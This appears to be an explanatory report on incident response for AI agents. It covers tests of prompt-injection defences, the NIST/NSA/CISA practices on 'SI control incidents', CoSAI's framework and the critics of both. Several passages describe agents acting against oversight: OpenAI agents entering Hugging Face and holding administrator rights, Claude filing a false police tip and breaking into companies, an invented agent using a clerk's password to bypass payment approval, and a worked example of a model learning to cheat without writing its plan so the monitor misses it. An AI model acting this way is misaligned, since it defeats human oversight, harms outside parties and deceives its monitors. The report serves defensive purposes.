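All three rules stop the original attack, but the first barely helps against the variants, and the second makes the assistant nearly useless for correspondence. The tester would have missed both problems without running the variants and the ordinary tasks.

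The firm can use these results to estimate each rule's weekly effects. With 1,000 ordinary tasks and ten attacks like the variants each week, the invoice rule would let through about 2.2 attacks and stop 30 tasks that the assistant would otherwise have completed. Blocking all outside messages would let through no attacks but stop 470 tasks. Holding messages for a clerk would let through 0.3 attacks and stop 15 tasks, but require about 70 approvals. Holding messages is the best choice here, unless a single leak would do more harm than losing most of the assistant's usefulness.

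The choice of variants matters more than the number of repetitions. If the ten variants were chosen at random and a rule stops them all, up to 26 per cent of other variants could still get through, at 95 per cent confidence. Repeating each of the ten a thousand times would not lower that limit. The tester should also keep some variants hidden from whoever writes the rule, whether a person or an agent, just as Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden. The ordinary tasks should include some that look suspicious but are legitimate, like the potato in the microwave. For this office, one might be a real supplier writing from a new address.

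*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, proposes further metrics, including the time taken to contain an unsafe action. The furniture maker could measure this by letting one test attack through on a copy of the mailbox and timing how long staff take to withdraw the assistant's permission to send email.

The firm should add the whole set to its regression tests, because later changes can undo a repair. One such change undid WebKit's repair after three years, and a supplier may replace an agent's model several times a year.

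## Incident guidance from NIST, CoSAI and their critics

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It contains ten voluntary practices for organizations that train and test the most capable agents, and covers incident response from preparation to restart. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes it as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the isolated environments in which developers test models.

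### Ten practices for training and evaluation

The agencies use the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use the term in official communications, so it doesn't imply that a system is smarter than people. The agencies define an SI agent much as others define an AI agent, so the furniture maker's email assistant would count as one.

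The agencies, though, wrote mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as emphasizing "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards", a description that fits the agents in OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests. The practices "may also apply" to companies that deploy such agents.

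Most of the examples below come from a legal analysis in the National Law Review.

| Stage | Practices | Examples of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organization and its staff | Give agents only the access a task needs, use machines once where possible, send network traffic through a monitored gateway, hold drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Testing and securing the monitors | Watch the model, harness, host computer and network, and keep agents away from the logs |
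| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Shutting down undesired activity | Save the model and its records, revoke credentials, rebuild compromised environments |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume | Check that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and record the remaining risk |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Sharing information publicly | Tell outsiders whose systems an agent exploited, even if they were not its final target |

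The Russian technology site iXBT, in *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), concludes that the agencies collected existing methods into a checklist and proposed nothing fundamentally new. This is true of most of the table, since security teams already limit access, revoke credentials and rebuild machines. The agencies also explicitly build on NIST's general incident guide, SP 800-61r3.

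The advice differs more in its assumptions about the agent. Operators should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". An evaluator who had assumed this would have checked whether Anthropic's supposedly offline tests were offline. Operators should also place canaries, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches something outside its bounds. Because a monitor may be a language model, operators should treat everything it reads from an agent as a possible attack on the monitor.

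### Control incidents and near-misses

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures must define the task's scope or ensure human oversight, and can be explicit or implicit. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

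An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take it. An action caused by a prompt injection counts as instructed because an attacker directed it. So does an action caused by a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone deliberately trained into the model. Three invented events involving the furniture maker's payments agent illustrate the distinction. In all three, the firm requires a clerk to approve each payment.

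| Event | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email tells the agent to pay a new account, and the agent pays | Cybersecurity incident, but not a control incident | An adversarial source directed the payment |
| The agent can't reach a clerk before a deadline, so it uses a clerk's password from a shared file to approve the payment | Control incident | Nobody told it to, and it got past a check that ensures human oversight |
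| The agent tries the same password, but the clerk happened to change it that morning | Near-miss | The payment failed only by luck |

In both of the first two events, the bank's records would show a payment that no clerk approved. In either case, the firm should cut the agent's access to the bank and classify the event later. The repair depends on the classification. After the first event, the firm has to stop outside text from directing payments. After the second, it has to remove the password from the file and find out why the agent treated a deadline as a reason to impersonate someone.

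Loose instructions make classification harder. If a clerk had written "get this paid today, whatever it takes", someone could argue that the firm directed the agent to use the password. The reference to implicit policies counts against that argument, since an ordinary employee would know that the approval rule still applied. That reference would probably also cover the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police, although Claude's instructions didn't forbid submitting forms.

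The exclusion of prompt injection follows a distinction that NIST staff had drawn in May. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed separating incidents in which AI is the object of an attack, including prompt injection and model theft, from those in which AI is the subject, because someone misuses it or it malfunctions. Control incidents are narrower than the second group because they exclude misuse by people, but they don't require harm, so an agent that escaped its test environment and then did nothing could still qualify.

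One event can belong to both categories. The Hugging Face intrusion was a control incident for OpenAI, whose agents caused it, and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face, whose systems the agents entered. The two companies therefore needed different procedures.

### Grading the incident and keeping the evidence

The agencies include severity scoring in the preparation stage, alongside drills and channels for outsiders to report problems. An operator should therefore set its severity levels before the first alert. OpenAI's staff may have had no such levels for the agents' message board. Classifying an event as a control incident also requires a judgement of severity, because an uninstructed action must be "significant" to count and the definition sets no threshold.

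Once an incident begins, operators should preserve the model's weights (the numbers produced by training) and intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training). They should also keep the test environment, its network logs and any actions or tool calls that a control rejected. The agencies limit this to what an investigation needs.

Saved weights matter because a model that misbehaves may behave differently after further training, and investigators can't rerun the incident without the earlier version. Anthropic could restart its models partway through the recorded runs only because it still had both the models and the transcripts. Records of rejected tool calls matter because a near-miss may leave no other trace.

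Investigators should have people verify the key facts and have models from a different family cross-check them, because a model from the same family might share the original model's blind spots. Hugging Face's experience is also a reason to arrange this early. It first tried commercial models, which refused to analyse the attack logs.

The logs can also create a privacy problem, since prompts and tool calls may contain personal or confidential data. The National Law Review's analysis advises companies to reconcile their rules for preserving evidence with their deletion schedules before an incident. Otherwise, responders may have to choose between destroying evidence and breaking a promise to delete customers' data.

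### Pausing similar agents and replaying the incident

Operators should automatically stop the affected runs, pause similar agents and investigate whether those agents took part or have the same control failure. They should also have shutdown policies for cases where a monitor fails or someone tampers with it, because they can't tell whether an unmonitored agent is behaving well.

"Similar" is hard to define because agents may share a model, a harness, a task or a set of credentials, and each kind of similarity gives a different list of agents to pause. OpenAI widened its shutdown in stages and still overlooked a saved version. An operator could prepare the lists in advance and pause the broadest one first, then release agents as it rules out each connection. Such a broad pause is easier for a laboratory than for a company whose customers depend on the agents.

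Before restarting, the operator should check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded actions to see whether the new monitor detects the break-in. A new run with the same model might not test the controls, because the agent could behave well the second time by chance.

If the monitor catches it, the result is less conclusive, because a recorded agent can't react to being blocked. A live agent may look for another route, as OpenAI's agents did just after midnight on 8 July. The operator should therefore follow the replay with closely supervised live runs. Senior leaders should allow work to resume only if they are satisfied with the remaining risk, so that it is clear who is responsible for the restart.

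### Recovery that doesn't teach a model to hide

When an incident happens during training, the operator also has to consider what the model learns from the response to it. The agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", which should neither reinforce the behaviour that led to the incident nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect.

The simpler danger is that training reinforces a break-in. If training has already rewarded one, as it did at OpenAI, the operator could return to a checkpoint from before the reward and fix the task before continuing.

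Concealment is harder to avoid, because the obvious remedy can cause it. Suppose a task is impossible, so a model can either cheat or admit failure. In this invented example, undetected cheating earns 1 point, detected cheating costs 1 point, and admitting failure earns nothing. The monitor reads the model's written reasoning. It catches 80 per cent of cheating when the model writes down its plan and 20 per cent when it doesn't. The average rewards are:

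Cheating with a written plan: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

Cheating without a written plan: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

Admitting failure: 0

Training reinforces whatever behaviour earns the most reward, so the penalty encourages the model to cheat without writing down its plan. The number of alerts would then fall, and the operator might conclude that the repair had worked.

One way to avoid this is to keep the monitor's verdict out of the reward and use it only to stop runs and alert people. Another is to reward the model for reporting that a task is broken, as OpenAI intends to do. If an honest report earned 1 point, it would score higher than either kind of cheating. But a model might then give up on tasks it could have solved. Similar laziness led Anthropic to leave some honesty training out of Mythos 5.

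### CoSAI's framework

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, covers a wider range of organizations and incidents in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). The framework is for defenders of AI systems in general, including companies that buy a model and build a product on it. One of its main subjects is prompt injection, which the October practices exclude. It also lists a "Rogue Agentic AI" incident, in which an agent takes unexpected actions.

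CoSAI bases its containment advice on the system's architecture. For a model with memory, responders reset the memory and isolate the session. For a system that fetches documents before it answers, they quarantine the suspect sources. For an agent, they disable tools and tighten its permissions. The advice covers what to switch off but not how quickly, and two agents with the same architecture can pose very different risks. The furniture maker's read-only assistant can wait for a responder to investigate, while its payments agent should lose its access immediately. Responders could use a grade for autonomy, such as CERT/CC's Agentic Impact Level, to decide how quickly to act.

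CoSAI also recommends making forensic copies before containment, including the model's weights and any database it uses. Resetting an agent's memory without a copy might delete the hidden instruction that caused the incident. But copying takes time, and a payments agent can move money in seconds. Responders could first revoke the agent's access to the bank, which leaves its memory intact, and then copy the memory before resetting it.

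A playbook is a prepared procedure for one type of incident. CoSAI's template has six parts:

- what the incident is
- how to detect it
- how to judge its severity and whom to notify
- how to contain it
- how to remove the cause and recover
- what to tell people inside and outside the organization

The framework contains six sample playbooks, all of which assume an attacker. Five deal with poisoned training data, prompt injection and other ways to plant material in a model's memory or document store, and the sixth deals with stolen cloud credentials. The framework lists the rogue agent as a type of incident but has no sample playbook for it, so a company that wants one would do better to start from the October practices.

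Each decision also has an owner. In CoSAI's example, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does the work, legal staff give advice, and communications staff are kept informed. A company that adopts the example should let the commander act before legal staff reply.

CoSAI divides duties between providers and consumers. Providers, such as developers of models and agents, are responsible for the model's robustness, its built-in guardrails and the security of the servers it runs on. Consumers, such as application developers and the organizations that use the product, control prompts and context, filter content within the application and detect incidents.

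The last duty is the hardest to carry out because a consumer may have no record of the attack, as with ShadowLeak. A provider that holds the relevant logs has to share the duty of detection or give the consumer access to them.

CoSAI suggests using material from incidents in later training, which can also conflict with training-safe recovery. This makes sense for prompt injections, where the model learns to ignore an attacker's text. It is riskier when the material shows the agent's own misbehaviour, because training against detected examples may teach the agent to hide it.

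### What carries over from software

More than 400 people from government, industry, academia and civil society took part in NIST's workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026. NIST summarized their views and its own plans in Internal Report 8621. In an abstract that NIST (2026) published for the workshop, Robert Saul, who leads the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, calls the older four-phase cycle proven but says each phase needs rethinking when the target is a model or an autonomous agent.

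The participants' recommendations suggest a similar view. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, they wanted rehearsals, inventories, common report formats and consistent terms, all of which software teams already use. For AI, though, an inventory has to list models, agents and their accounts as well as computers, and a rehearsal has to include an agent that fails.

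Responders can contain malicious software by disconnecting an infected laptop, but this approach works poorly for AI agents. The payments agent may run on a supplier's servers and act through an email account, an accounting program and a bank, so disconnecting an office computer would not affect it. Stopping the agent's process would end one run, but any other copy with the same credentials could still use its permissions.

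The report therefore identifies containment by authorization as needing more work. In this approach, responders withdraw the agent's permissions at the services where it acts, wherever the agent is running. They can also withdraw only some permissions. The furniture maker could revoke the agent's right to make payments but let it keep reading invoices, so that clerks still get help with their work.

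This works only if the agent has its own identity. If it shares a clerk's account, revoking the account locks out the clerk, and the bank's log can't show which of them made a payment. The firm also needs a current list of the agent's permissions and someone on call who can revoke each one. Responders also have to look for any access the agent has acquired for itself, as OpenAI's agents did.

Faults are also harder to reproduce reliably than in ordinary software, because an agent can respond differently to the same input. Rerunning the agent can show how often a failure occurs, but evidence of exactly what happened in the original event has to come from records made at the time. Participants also wanted monitoring of the model's reasoning, because network and login records may not show a prompt injection or a change in behaviour.

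Responsibility is often split among several companies. A customer may buy an agent from a reseller that runs another company's model on a third company's cloud, and each may control part of the records or the repair. Participants recommended contracts with audit rights, promises to preserve evidence and deadlines for notice. A government department can probably get such terms, but a furniture maker usually has to accept the supplier's standard contract, so it would benefit mainly if large buyers made these terms standard.

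Participants also warned that an agent's failure may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Automatic shutdown could help, but it requires good information about what to shut down. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that organizations that can't establish an incident's scope may suspend far more than necessary. It therefore proposes evaluating AI systems by how well people can observe and contain them.

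NIST plans to update SP 800-61 in response. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST may also revise its guides to log management and information sharing, and it plans to create a community where organizations can compare experiences. It has set no deadlines. Until Part B exists, if an ordinary company's agent deletes a database with no attacker involved, the company has to adapt advice written mainly for laboratories.

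### The criticism that victims and identities are missing

The Mitiga executive who wrote in TechRadar about the Medicare portal praises the October practices for applying incident response to a new kind of failure, but thinks they neglect the victims. By his count, four developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized actions between July and October 2026, and in about half, the actions reached an outside party. None of the outside organizations was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so the practices were not written for them.

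His second criticism concerns identity systems, which manage accounts, tokens and permissions. The practices have operators monitor the model, harness, host and network, but don't list identity as a layer. A deployed agent acts through its accounts, and the services it uses keep logs that the agent doesn't write. He recommends giving every agent its own short-lived credentials, learning its normal behaviour from those logs and alerting when it changes. He helps run a security company, so he probably has a commercial interest in persuading businesses to monitor their systems more closely.

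The complaint about victims is partly an objection to the document's scope. The agencies say they wrote for organizations that train and test agents, and better containment at those organizations protects everyone outside them. Operators should also share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. Companies that deploy agents have separate guidance in "Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services", which CISA, the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published in May. TinyFish quotes its advice to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

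That still leaves out bystanders, such as the Philadelphia police or the companies that Claude broke into, which neither trained nor deployed the agent. To them the event is an intrusion or a false report, so ordinary security guidance applies. But the critic fills a gap by recommending that bystanders keep logs long enough to have them when a late notice arrives, and that they be easy to contact.

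The criticism about identity is stronger, though he overstates it. The agencies ask operators to limit agents' access and revoke credentials, and ExecutiveGov notes that they also refer to a separate report on protecting identity tokens. The gap is in monitoring, and it matters even to the laboratories the agencies wrote for. OpenAI's agents held administrator rights over the package service for almost nine days before staff removed them. An alert for new administrator accounts might have revealed the agents' access much sooner, without anyone having to interpret their reasoning.

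He also objects that the definition excludes prompt injection. The exclusion does little harm if an organization sends such cases to its ordinary security team, but it would matter if a company counted only control incidents and reported none while outsiders were regularly hijacking its agents.

### Evidence that the guidance works

The October practices draw on earlier guidance and on NIST's experience of running secure tests of advanced models. That is a reasonable basis for advice, but it doesn't measure results. The detailed accounts of the practices and of NIST's workshop cite no comparison between organizations that followed such guidance and those that didn't, and the October practices are too recent to have a track record.

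Some indirect evidence supports individual steps. In the AIR experiments, agents cleaned up after incidents more often when developers had written the cleanup steps in advance. This supports using playbooks, though the experiments used benchmark tasks. The UK's AISI, which had live network monitoring, discovered its incident much sooner than Anthropic discovered its breaches, but the two organizations differed in many other ways.

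The National Law Review's analysis predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, even though they are voluntary and not legal advice. A court could then ask whether a company preserved model weights or paused similar agents, although no one yet knows how much either step reduces harm.

Drills could provide better evidence fairly cheaply. An organization could give two teams the same simulated escape, have only one follow the practices, and compare how long each takes to revoke the agent's access and how many affected systems it misses. NIST plans to use exercises and real incidents to look for gaps in its guidance. Real incidents would be more useful for this if independent investigators examined them. A bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in September would create a five-member federal board with no regulatory powers to investigate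 them.
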